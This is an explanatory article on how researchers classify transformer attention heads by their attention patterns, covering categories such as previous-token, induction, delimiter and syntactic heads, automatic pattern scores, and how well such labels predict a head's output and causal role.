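# Classifying attention heads by their attention patterns: categories, automatic scores and what the labels predict

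## What an attention pattern is and what a head category claims

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind BERT, GPT and almost every language model since. Heads move information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for many experiments, has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12, and large models have thousands. Researchers sort heads into types by the words they attend to, with names such as "previous-token head" or "syntactic head". How informative such a name is depends on what the head computes and how much of that computation the name describes.

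### Tokens, layers and heads

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The language model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, attention heads run side by side, usually followed by a feed-forward network. Both add their results to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A feed-forward network handles each position separately, so anything the model uses at one position from elsewhere in the text must have come through a head.

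Researchers refer to heads by number. Head 5.1 is head 1 of layer 5, with both counts starting from zero.

### How a head computes its attention weights

At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token and the keys of the tokens it may attend to decide the weights. The values carry the content that the head passes on. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the weight that token i gives to token j is

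$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here q is a query, k is a key, d_h is the number of entries in each, and m runs over all the tokens that token i may attend to. Dividing by the square root of d_h keeps the products of queries and keys from growing with d_h. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum over m makes the weights for token i add up to 1. These last two steps are called softmax.

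In an imaginary example, a head with d_h = 4 processes the text "Mary saw the dog". The query at "dog" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key at "the" is (0, 2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 0 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 3. The scores for the other tokens are 1 for "Mary", 0 for "saw" and 1 for "dog" itself. In text order, the exponentials of the four scores are 2.72, 1, 20.09 and 2.72, which sum to about 26.5. Dividing each by that sum gives attention weights of 0.10, 0.04, 0.76 and 0.10. The score for "the" is two points higher than the scores for "Mary" and "dog", so its weight is more than seven times theirs.

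These four numbers are one row of the attention pattern, the matrix of all the head's weights on this text. With made-up values for the other rows, it might be:

| Current token | Mary | saw | the | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1.00 | | | |
| saw | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| the | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Most of the weight lies one step to the left of the diagonal, so a researcher would probably call this a previous-token head. To score the pattern, the researcher first defines the target set, the tokens to which a head of the category should attend from each position. For a previous-token head, this is the single preceding token. The average weight on it, excluding "Mary", which has no predecessor, is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.77. This average is a pattern score, and the category the researcher assigns based on it is a pattern label.

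Heads in trained models are rarely this tidy. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small four-layer model and found that its clearest previous-token head, 1.1, places only around 60% of its attention on the previous token. They also found a second behaviour in the same head, tied to punctuation, brackets and line breaks.

### Encoders, generative models and special tokens

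The empty cells in the table come from how developers train generative models such as GPT-2. At every position, the model has to predict the next token. If "saw" could attend to "the", the answer would be among the inputs, and training would teach the model nothing useful. The designers therefore block all later positions, in practice by setting their scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Each token can then attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it puts all its attention on itself, which gives the 1.00 in the top row.

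BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, designed to represent a complete text for tasks like classification or question answering. It learns to reconstruct hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so later tokens don't need to be blocked and every row of the pattern can be full. A head in BERT can therefore attend one token ahead, which is impossible in GPT-2.

The difference has also split the literature. In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey only generative models and exclude the BERT studies because they consider many of their conclusions out of date. That limit is defensible for a survey of current systems, but much of the early work on delimiter and syntactic heads is about BERT, so readers who start with such a survey will miss it.

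Special tokens are input tokens that don't correspond to any word in the text. BERT's input begins with a classification token, CLS, whose final vector can represent the whole input, and each of the input's one or two passages ends with a separator token, SEP. Many generative models have a token that marks the beginning or end of a document. Special tokens matter for classifying heads because a head can put a lot of weight on them, as it can on the first token of a text, regardless of what the text is about.

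### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The weights are only half of what a head computes. Once it has them, the head takes the value vectors, averages them in the proportions that the weights give, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream of the current token. Since the value matrix and the output matrix always act one after the other, one can merge them into a single matrix, W_OV, and write the output of the head at position i as

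$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where x_j is the residual stream at position j. The query and key matrices likewise merge into a single matrix that produces the scores. Elhage and colleagues call these two halves the QK circuit, for query and key, and the OV circuit, for output and value. The QK circuit decides where the head attends. The OV circuit decides what a token contributes to the output once the head attends to it. In the usual shorthand the head "reads" from one position and "writes" to another.

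A thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues shows how far apart the two are. Run a model once and record the attention pattern of every head. Then run it again, but put the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones. Only the OV circuits do any work in the second run, and one could alter them at will while the patterns stayed exactly as they were. (In an ordinary run of a model with several layers, what earlier heads write does affect where later heads attend. The separation holds within a single head.)

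Two heads with the same attention pattern can have opposite effects on the model's output. Suppose two imaginary heads share a pattern that includes the row computed above for "dog", with weights 0.10, 0.04, 0.76 and 0.10. To keep the arithmetic short, the residual stream has only two numbers per token: (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "saw", (2, 1) for "the" and (0, 2) for "dog". The weighted average is (1.62, 1.00). The first head's OV circuit leaves this unchanged, so the head adds (1.62, 1.00) to the residual stream at "dog". The second head's OV circuit reverses every sign, so that head adds (−1.62, −1.00). If a later layer makes "barked" a more likely next word when the first number is higher, the first head raises the probability of "barked" and the second lowers it. Any pattern score will still give both heads the same value, because their attention patterns are identical.

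A classification by attention alone would put five heads of GPT-2 small in one class, although two of them have the opposite effect on the output from the other three. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend strongly from the last position to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the prediction. When the researchers passed names through the OV circuits of these heads, the same name was among the five most likely next tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, and they pass the same test at 98% if the sign of their OV matrices is flipped. The researchers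 also replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with other names. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank for each of the first three heads and grew for the other two.

Opposite signs are the extreme case, but heads with the same pattern can also carry different parts of what is stored at a position. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most heads in one layer of their model help attend to the previous token, and then tested whether these heads all move the same information. The parts of the residual stream they read from overlapped about as little as chance would predict, or less, and most of the heads also seemed to write to different parts. The researchers call these effects weak, so this is only tentative evidence that the heads move different information.

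Researchers still classify heads by their patterns, largely because it is convenient. According to *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), one can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, whereas the values that a head moves are dense vectors whose individual entries need not correspond to anything a person could name.

### Three claims in one name

A researcher who calls head 1.1 a previous-token head may be claiming only that it attends mostly to the preceding token. Readers tend to take the name to mean more. They may think that the head writes the preceding token's identity into the current position, which is a claim about the OV circuit. Or they may think that the model depends on the head for some task that needs this information, such as continuing a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. That is a claim about the head's causal function, and it also concerns the rest of the model,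 since later components have to use what the head wrote. A pattern score measures only where the head attends. It is some evidence for the other two claims, because a head cannot pass on information from a token to which it gives no weight, but the output of a high-scoring head may still be useless, redundant or opposite in sign to what one expected.

The usual way to test the last claim is ablation, which means removing a head's contribution to the residual stream and measuring how the model's output changes. One can set the contribution to zero, or replace it with the head's average over many inputs or with its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that setting it to zero gave noisy results and preferred the average, perhaps because later parts of a model depend on the average contribution.

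An ablation can support a stronger or weaker claim about a head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks the possible claims from weakest to strongest as correlation, decodability (the information is present in the head's activity), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. In GPT-2 small, Huang zeroed each head in turn on a copying task, picked the five with the largest effect and tested them again on fresh examples. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for randomly drawn heads. The effect is real, but the same heads also mattered for an unrelated arithmetic task, where the average drop was only 0.139 smaller than on copying. A larger rerun confirmed the effect on copying, but the gap between the two tasks shrank to 0.056, a difference that randomly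 drawn heads could easily show by chance. Huang therefore claims only an intervention effect and does not say that the five heads perform the copying.

A small loss after ablating a head may also understate the head's role, because other heads can compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads took over part of the job.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) tests fairly directly how well the first claim predicts the third. The task is to answer questions from a long text when the answer cannot simply be copied from the relevant passage. The researchers ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by how much each head's output raises the score of the right answer when the head attends to the passage. Ablating the top 50 heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers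 from 0.401 to zero. When they ranked the heads by attention weights alone, ablating the top 50 reduced it only to 0.148. The attention ranking therefore included many of the heads that matter but missed some. On two of the six models tested, the two rankings did about equally well, and on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, ablating the heads ranked highest by attention did more damage. In this task, attention weights are thus a usable but unreliable guide to a head's causal function.

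### Why researchers label heads

The first reason is that nobody can study every head of a large model by hand, and a score computed for all of them helps researchers choose where to begin. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool of the same name that they built at Anthropic. It opens with a scatter plot of all the heads in a model on whichever scores the user selects, because heads at the extremes of a score often do something interpretable. The researchers use their score for induction heads as a proxy to find candidates, which they then examine by other means.

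Labels also let researchers compare models. Head 5.1 in one model has no particular relation to head 5.1 in another, but researchers can compare how many previous-token heads each model has and in which layers. The data for such comparisons is growing quickly. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, now displays more than 36,000 heads from 37 models.

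If a head always attends one token back, engineers can save computation by replacing its queries and keys with a fixed pattern, and if a head contributes nothing, they can delete it. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that in pruning experiments many heads can be removed with minimal loss of performance, but removing certain others does serious harm, and which heads are critical varies with the task. Engineers could therefore use labels to choose which heads to delete only if the labels predicted that harm.

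## Categories named by inspection and collected in surveys

Most names for types of attention heads come from researchers who plotted attention patterns and kept seeing the same few. The first lists date from 2018 and 2019 and mainly describe translation systems and BERT. From 2021 on, researchers working on generative models added more types, and survey writers then collected the names, each using a different principle. Some patterns now have several names, and the same name sometimes refers to two different patterns.

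### Translation systems and BERT, 2018 to 2019

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) examined the encoder heads of transformers built for machine translation, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) summarises that study's list of patterns as attention to the token itself, to the previous or next token, and to the end of the sentence.

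A year later Clark and colleagues drew up a longer list for BERT: heads that attend to the previous token, the next token, CLS, SEP or punctuation, and heads that attend broadly over the whole text. Heads in early layers attended more to CLS, those in middle layers to SEP, and those in the final layers to periods and commas. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when its specialised function does not apply. Clark and colleagues suggested that it then attends to a special token, which would mean that a delimiter head does nothing on the inputs where the pattern appears. Ferrando and colleagues credit the same idea to Vig and Belinkov, who studied GPT-2 in 2019.

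Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, named the pictures instead of the tokens. They looked through attention patterns from the original BERT and from copies that they had fine-tuned, which means trained further on one task, such as judging whether two sentences paraphrase each other. A blog post had already described six patterns in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues settled on five classes:

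- **Vertical:** one or more columns of the matrix stand out, because most tokens attend to the same few tokens, mainly CLS and SEP.
- **Diagonal:** the weight lies along the diagonal, because each token attends to the one before or after it.
- **Vertical plus diagonal:** both kinds of line appear in one picture.
- **Block:** when the input consists of two sentences, tokens attend within their own sentence, which produces squares.
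- **Heterogeneous:** the pattern changes with the input and has no distinct structure.

The heterogeneous class contains every pattern that doesn't fit the other four. The researchers thought this class was the most likely to contain heads that track grammar or meaning. In a separate test, they searched the original BERT for heads that link a word to the people or things involved in what it describes. Two of the 144 heads stood out. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both attended strongly from "agitated" to "he". The researchers call this limited evidence, and it doesn't establish what most heterogeneous patterns are.

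In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) estimated how much each encoder head in their translation models contributes to the predicted word, then examined attention patterns, mainly those of the heads that contributed most. They named three types of head. A positional head attends to a neighbouring token. A syntactic head attends to a word in a particular grammatical relation to the current one, such as the subject of a verb. A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Each of their models, whether it translated into Russian, German or French, had one rare-word head, always in the first layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, counting only sentences whose rarest token was not among the 500 most common.

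This list has no delimiter head, possibly because of the method. When Voita and colleagues measured how sharply a head focuses on one token, they left out the end-of-sentence symbol because they did not consider it a real token. Rogers and colleagues criticise similar exclusions in studies of BERT, arguing that if a model uses its attention to special tokens, conclusions based only on attention between words are not warranted.

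Another type of head appears to reassemble words that the tokenizer has split, such as "happiness" into "happi" and "ness", by attending to the other pieces of the current word. Correia and colleagues (2019) found such heads in translation encoders, and later work found them in large generative models too.

### Types added by work on generative models

Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain how a generative model continues a sequence it has already seen once. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the model becomes more likely to predict B, whatever A and B are. As Ferrando and colleagues describe this work, the behavior requires two heads in different layers. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one step back and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, an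 induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to B and copies B into the prediction.

The BERT lists already included the previous-token head as one kind of positional head, but later work gave it a role in a mechanism. The induction head was new, and its name covers both where the head attends and the copying done by its OV circuit. In their 2022 study of sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues added the duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to earlier occurrences of the same token, for instance from the second "John" to the first. They hypothesized that its output passes on the position of the earlier occurrence.

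Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) picked out such heads by eye in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Their model had two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward networks. They ran it on the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and plotted each head's attention pattern as a heatmap. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the string contains the same three-token sequence three times.

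Only head 0.0 showed the unbroken line just below the main diagonal that marks a previous-token head. An induction head produces short diagonal strokes further to the left. At the second "D" it attends to the first "urs", because "urs" followed "D" the first time. One row down, at the second "urs", it attends to the first "ley", one column further right. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 showed these strokes clearly. A duplicate-token head would produce nearly the same pattern one column to the left, since it would attend from the second "D" to the first "D". Readers therefore need to check the column labels as well as the shape to tell the two apart.

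An induction head has no target in a passage where nothing repeats, so its heatmap would not show the strokes. Researchers who look only at ordinary sentences can therefore miss the type, which may be one reason it is absent from the BERT lists.

Researchers still name categories by inspection. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) describe four patterns in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 272 heads, as it answers multiple-choice exam questions. In a BOS sink, such as head 31.1, nearly all the attention weight goes to the special token at the beginning of the text. In the diagonal pattern, as in head 33.7, each token attends to itself. A uniform head, such as 2.6, spreads its attention broadly, and they found this pattern mostly in the lower layers. They call the fourth pattern, shown by head 12.7, random and describe it as sparse.

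According to Sok and colleagues, a significant majority of heads show either the BOS sink or the diagonal pattern. They suspect that both kinds are redundant, and their paper mainly covers deleting sink heads. They argue that a diagonal head, in which each token attends only to itself, acts as an identity map and adds no new context. Such a head cannot bring in anything from other tokens, but its OV circuit may still change each token's own vector in ways that later layers use.

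### How three surveys sort the heads

Rogers and colleagues reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT in 2020. They presented the lists of Raganato and Tiedemann, Clark and colleagues, and Kovaleva and colleagues side by side without merging them, then discussed heads under two headings, linguistic functions and attention to special tokens. Most of that discussion covers syntactic heads, on which the evidence was mixed. Two studies found that some heads attend to the objects of verbs more often than position alone would explain, but their results differed on subjects, adverbs and adjectives. Both concluded that no single head contains a sentence's complete grammatical structure. The survey includes the heads that join pieces of words, but its discussion of heads cites Voita and colleagues only on syntax and omits their rare-word head.

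Ferrando and colleagues divide heads into two groups according to what researchers can interpret about them. The first group has intelligible attention patterns and consists of positional heads (including previous-token heads), subword joiner heads, syntactic heads and duplicate-token heads. The second group has interpretable QK and OV circuits and includes induction heads, copying heads, successor heads (which raise the probability of "Tuesday" after attending to "Monday") and copy suppression heads (which lower the probability of a token that the model was about to repeat). They list attention sinks separately, under other noteworthy properties, and have no entry for rare-word heads or broad heads.

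This division is useful because it separates claims about where a head attends from claims about what it writes. A copying head is one whose OV circuit makes the attended token more likely as the next token. The definition doesn't specify which tokens the head attends to, so no attention pattern could identify one. But the division also depends partly on how far research has progressed. Induction heads have one of the most recognisable patterns, as the Dursley heatmaps show, and they are in the circuit group because researchers have also worked out their circuits. If someone did the same for duplicate-token heads, they could move to the circuit group without any change in the heads themselves.

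Zheng and colleagues sort heads by function, assigning them to four stages by analogy with human problem solving. Knowledge recalling heads retrieve something the model learned in training; in-context identification heads pick out structure, grammar and meaning in the text at hand; latent reasoning heads combine the information; and expression preparation heads turn the result into an answer. Nearly all the categories originally defined by attention patterns fall under in-context identification, including previous-token, positional, rare-word, duplicate-token, syntactic and subword heads. Induction heads fall under latent reasoning, so they belong to a different stage from previous-token heads, even though the two depend on each other in the mechanism described above.

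The scheme does not include delimiter heads or attention sinks. It organizes heads by reasoning step, and a head that contributes little to the answer has no obvious place in that sequence. As a result, the survey omits one of the two patterns that Sok and colleagues report as most common in a current model. Some placements are also hard to justify from the descriptions given. For example, a "constant head" spreads its attention evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question. Zheng and colleagues classify it as knowledge recalling, although nothing in that pattern requires stored knowledge.

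They also change one definition. Their "duplicate head" gives more attention to tokens that appear several times in the text, whereas Wang and colleagues define it as a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. In "the dog saw the cat", a head that fits their definition could attend from "cat" to both occurrences of "the". Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the head would have no target at "cat", because "cat" has not appeared before. Scoring heads by the two definitions could therefore produce different lists of duplicate-token heads.

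### Names, targets and shapes

The table gives one name for each category and lists the others in use.

| Category | Target set | Other names in use | Basis of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional head | The token at a fixed distance from the current one | Diagonal | Position |
| Previous-token head | The token one step back | Previous head, diagonal | Position |
| Next-token head | The token one step ahead (encoders only) | Diagonal | Position |
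| Self-attending head | The current token | Diagonal | Position |
| Duplicate-token head | Earlier occurrences of the current token | Duplicate head | Token identity |
| Induction head | The token after an earlier occurrence of the current token | None in common use | Token identity and position |
| Subword head | Earlier pieces of the current word | Subword joiner, subword merge head | Word boundaries |
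| Rare-word head | The least frequent tokens in the sentence | Rare words head | Token identity (frequency) |
| Delimiter head | CLS, SEP, the end of the sentence, punctuation | Vertical | Token identity |
| Sink head | Usually the first token of the text | BOS sink, vertical | Position and token identity |
| Syntactic head | The word in a given grammatical relation to the current one | Named by relation, such as subject or object | Grammar |
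| Broad head | All visible tokens, in similar proportions | Uniform | Picture shape |
| Block head | All tokens in the same sentence of a pair | None in common use | Picture shape |
| Heterogeneous head | None fixed | Random (a near match) | Picture shape |

The last column explains most of the overlap. Position, token identity and grammar are separate properties, so one token can fit several categories at once. In "happiness", the token before "ness" is also the earlier piece of the same word, so a previous-token head and a subword head both attend to it. In "very very good", the token before the second "very" is also its duplicate. Inspecting the attention weights on texts like these cannot show which label is right.

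Syntactic and positional categories overlap systematically. English puts most adjectives directly before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the previous token will link many nouns to their adjectives. On news text, Voita and colleagues compared their heads with a rule that always picks the most common relative position for a given relation. The rule was right 72% of the time from nouns to their adjectives and the best head 74%, so that head is barely distinguishable from a positional head on this relation. From verbs to their objects, the rule was right 41% of the time and the best head 78%, so the syntactic label adds information beyond position. To address this overlap, Kovaleva and colleagues excluded sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart.

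A head can also belong to several categories because it does several things. Voita and colleagues found heads that attend both from subjects to verbs and from verbs to objects. A scheme that allows only one label per head must either omit one of these behaviours or include a mixed class, such as Kovaleva and colleagues' vertical plus diagonal.

The name of a shape can also be mistaken for the name of a target. A vertical line means that many positions attend to the same token, but that token could be any word or symbol. Kovaleva and colleagues at first expected some of these lines to mark words that matter for a task, such as negations in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another. They tested this by adding up the attention that each head gives to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and the special tokens. A few heads did pay more attention to nouns, direct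 objects or negations after fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible compared with those for CLS and SEP. The "vertical" and "delimiter" categories therefore largely coincide in BERT, though researchers had to measure the targets to establish this because attention to task-relevant words could have produced the same shape.

Two later accounts, by Rogers and colleagues and by Ferrando and colleagues, slightly broaden Kovaleva and colleagues' vertical pattern by describing it as attention to special tokens and punctuation. Kovaleva and colleagues did not include punctuation among the features they measured, and it probably comes from Clark and colleagues' list.

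Outside BERT, too, a vertical column in the heatmap does not always mean that a head attends to delimiters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show the attention pattern of head 1.5, one of their two induction heads, on a text that contains "Brazil" and "UFC". The head attends to these names from many later positions, which produces columns although neither name is a delimiter. Conversely, a head that always attended to the most recent comma would be a delimiter head, but its heatmap would show a staircase of short vertical segments because the target moves with every new comma.

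"Diagonal" means different things in different papers. In their BERT study, Kovaleva and colleagues use it for attention to the previous or next token, which brings in information from a neighbour. Sok and colleagues use it for tokens that attend to themselves, which brings in no information from other tokens. Their argument that diagonal heads may be redundant therefore does not apply to the heads that Kovaleva and colleagues called diagonal.

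### What inspection leaves open

A list of head types made by looking at plots gives little idea of how common each type is. Rogers and colleagues warn that visualisations often show hand-picked examples and should not be taken as definitive evidence. Sok and colleagues print one heatmap for each of their four patterns and give no count of heads to support their claim of a "significant majority".

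Kovaleva and colleagues labelled around 400 attention patterns by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest. Each labelled item was one head's pattern on one input, so a head that looks vertical on some inputs and heterogeneous on others counts towards both classes. The vertical class made up 30% of the patterns in this sample, which is not necessarily the share of heads that are vertical. Ferrando and colleagues cite the study as showing that most attention heads in BERT have vertical patterns, but the hand-labelled sample does not support that, at least when patterns that mix vertical and diagonal lines are excluded.

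A handful of plots also can't show that a head behaves the same way on other texts. In Gemma-3-4B, heads seemed to keep their patterns when the input changed, and Sok and colleagues take this as a sign that the patterns are fixed traits of the trained model. They add that this still needs rigorous testing. Head 1.5 shows why. It looked like a clear induction head on the Dursley string, and its attention to names like "Brazil" appeared only on other texts.

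A head's contribution to the model is even harder to see in a heatmap. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how well the standard account of induction explains what heads 1.5 and 1.6 do. They kept the real input on the routes into these heads that the account requires, such as the one from the previous-token head, and replaced the input on every other route with activity from an unrelated text. Then they measured how much this changed the model's prediction errors on ordinary web text. The standard account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 100% means no change on any example and 0% means the account does no better than assuming the two heads don't matter.

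They improved their account in steps. Several heads in the first layer attend to the current token itself, and the induction heads apparently read what these heads write. Adding those routes brought the score to 48.6%. Allowing the heads to match the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. Many of the words the account still got wrong, such as "Newport", had occurred earlier in the text. The researchers concluded that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which makes earlier tokens more likely to appear again whether or not the preceding words match. Adding the routes that parroting needs raised the score to 73.5%. The researchers had used heatmaps to find the right two heads, but the label "induction head" described only part of what those heads did.

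## Scores on ordinary text for position, delimiters and syntax

Once a researcher has defined a target set, a program can measure how strongly each head attends to it across thousands of sentences. Scores for positions and special tokens require only the text and the attention weights. For grammar, the researcher also needs to know which words are related, using either an automatic parser or sentences that linguists have annotated.

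### Position and special tokens

Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this position was always one token back or ahead. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) instead averaged the weights in *What Does BERT Look At?*, running BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five put more than half on the next token.

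The two rules can classify the same head differently. A head that always gives 0.4 of its attention to the previous token and spreads the other 0.6 thinly over 30 tokens passes the 90% rule, because the previous token always has the largest weight, but its average weight on that token is only 0.4. A head that gives the previous token all its attention at 60 positions out of 100 and none at the other 40 has an average of 0.6 but fails the 90% rule. The choice of rule hardly mattered for Voita and colleagues, because the largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head they found.

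The usual score for delimiters is the average share of a head's attention that goes to them. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to SEP. That is over thirty times the 1/64 that SEP would get if attention were spread evenly, since most of their passages had 128 tokens, two of them SEP.

Broad heads have no target set, so Clark and colleagues measured the entropy of their weights, which is highest when a head spreads its attention evenly. In the last layer, the entropy at the CLS position averaged 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens.

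### Scoring syntax with a parser

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, its parent, and labels the link. In "The committee quickly approved the new budget", the parent of "committee" is "approved", and the label is subject. "Budget" depends on "approved" as its object, "quickly" depends on it as an adverb, and "new" depends on "budget" as an adjective. (Linguists call the parent the "head" of the relation, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

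To score an attention head on grammatical objects, a program finds the other word that receives the most weight from each object in the corpus and checks whether that word is the object's verb. The head's accuracy is the share of objects for which it is. Attention from verbs to their objects gets a separate score.

Voita and colleagues scored four relations in both directions on 50,000 English sentences, which they parsed automatically. Clark and colleagues also scored both directions on annotated articles from the Wall Street Journal. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), Htut, Phang and colleagues used an annotated set of English sentences and a larger version of BERT with 384 heads. They ignored direction, counting a link as correct whichever word was the parent.

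Automatic parsers make mistakes, so a head can score lower for not matching a wrong parse. Annotation conventions also affect the score. In possessives such as "the company's profits", one of BERT's heads marks the "'s" as the word that depends on "profits", while the annotation marks "company". Clark and colleagues counted the "'s" as correct, and the head's accuracy of 80.5% relies on that decision.

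BERT's tokenizer splits about 8% of the words in the Journal articles into pieces, but a parse links whole words. Clark and colleagues therefore summed the attention weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so that the weights from each word still total 1. Summing can change which word receives the most weight. If the two pieces of "happiness" receive 0.20 and 0.15 and another word receives 0.30, "happiness" ranks first with 0.35.

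All three studies also excluded special tokens when finding the largest weight, so a head could put 0.95 of its attention on SEP and 0.03 on the right verb and still get full credit. According to Clark and colleagues, excluding these tokens makes no significant difference to the accuracy of most heads, but the scores do not measure how strong the attention is.

High accuracy on objects also doesn't show where other words attend. A head in which every word attended to the nearest verb could have the same accuracy on objects as head 8-10 (in Clark and colleagues' numbering). Head 8-10 looks specialised because objects attend to their verbs and words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP.

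### Why the positional baseline matters

A positional head can be mistaken for a syntactic one, so all three studies compared their heads with the best rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than this baseline's.

The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation, followed by the baseline, in per cent. For Voita and colleagues' English–Russian models, it shows the better of the two directions.

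| Relation | Clark and colleagues, BERT | Htut and colleagues, large BERT | Voita and colleagues, news | Voita and colleagues, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 52 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Object and verb | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 78 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adverb and its parent | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

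Results for objects agree closely across three studies with different models, texts and parses. In each, the best head is right about twice as often as the fixed-distance baseline. An article or adjective usually comes between an English verb and its object, so no fixed distance works well. For adjectives, the baseline comes within ten points of the best head in every column.

Scores for the other relations that Clark and colleagues tested vary as widely. Their best head for determiners, such as "the", reached 94.3% against a baseline of 51.7%, and their best head for objects of prepositions reached 76.3% against 34.6%. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", the best head reached 70.4% against 70.2%, which barely distinguishes it from a positional head.

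Head 4-10 was the best of the 144 at four relations: modifying nouns, adjectives, auxiliary verbs and passive auxiliaries (the "was" in "was sold"). The best fixed rule for all four is to pick the next word, but 4-10 appears to do more than attend to the next token. It links passive auxiliaries to their verbs 82.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the fixed rule. Clark and colleagues also list no head in layer 4 among those that put most of their attention on the next token.

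Voita and colleagues do not say whether their 10% margin means percentage points or a tenth of the baseline. On adverbs in subtitles, their best head is nine points above the baseline, which is more than a quarter of the baseline's value, so it would fail if the margin is in percentage points but pass if it is a tenth of the baseline. When the baseline is very high, no head can pass under either reading. For example, BERT's best head for particles, such as "up" in "gave up", is right 99.1% of the time, but the baseline is right 91.4% of the time.

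A head might also follow a simple rule other than a fixed distance. For example, a head that always attended from a verb to the nearest earlier noun would beat the baseline on subjects without tracking grammar. It would wrongly attend to "lawyer" in "The letters from the lawyer arrived", but in many ordinary sentences the nearest earlier noun is the subject.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads link a phrase to an earlier mention of the same person or thing, a relation for which the obvious shortcut is matching words rather than position. Picking the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, picking the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and the best head reached 65%. The 52% baseline is the more useful comparison because a duplicate-token head could achieve roughly that score.

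### One head does not parse a sentence

Clark and colleagues scored each BERT head on all syntactic relations together. The best head found the right parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. A small parser that they trained on the attention weights of all heads, together with information about the words themselves, reached 77%. Any grammar that BERT's attention reflects is therefore spread over many heads.

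Htut and colleagues came to the same conclusion with a different method. They used each head's attention weights to build the tree with the highest total weight that connects all the words, then compared it with the correct parse. The trees matched the parse only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next.

They also scored a BERT with random weights. Its best heads reached between 11% and 23%, depending on the relation. This is a weaker test than the positional baseline for nearly every relation, but it shows that when only the best of 384 heads is reported, some head will look good by luck, especially when a relation is rare.

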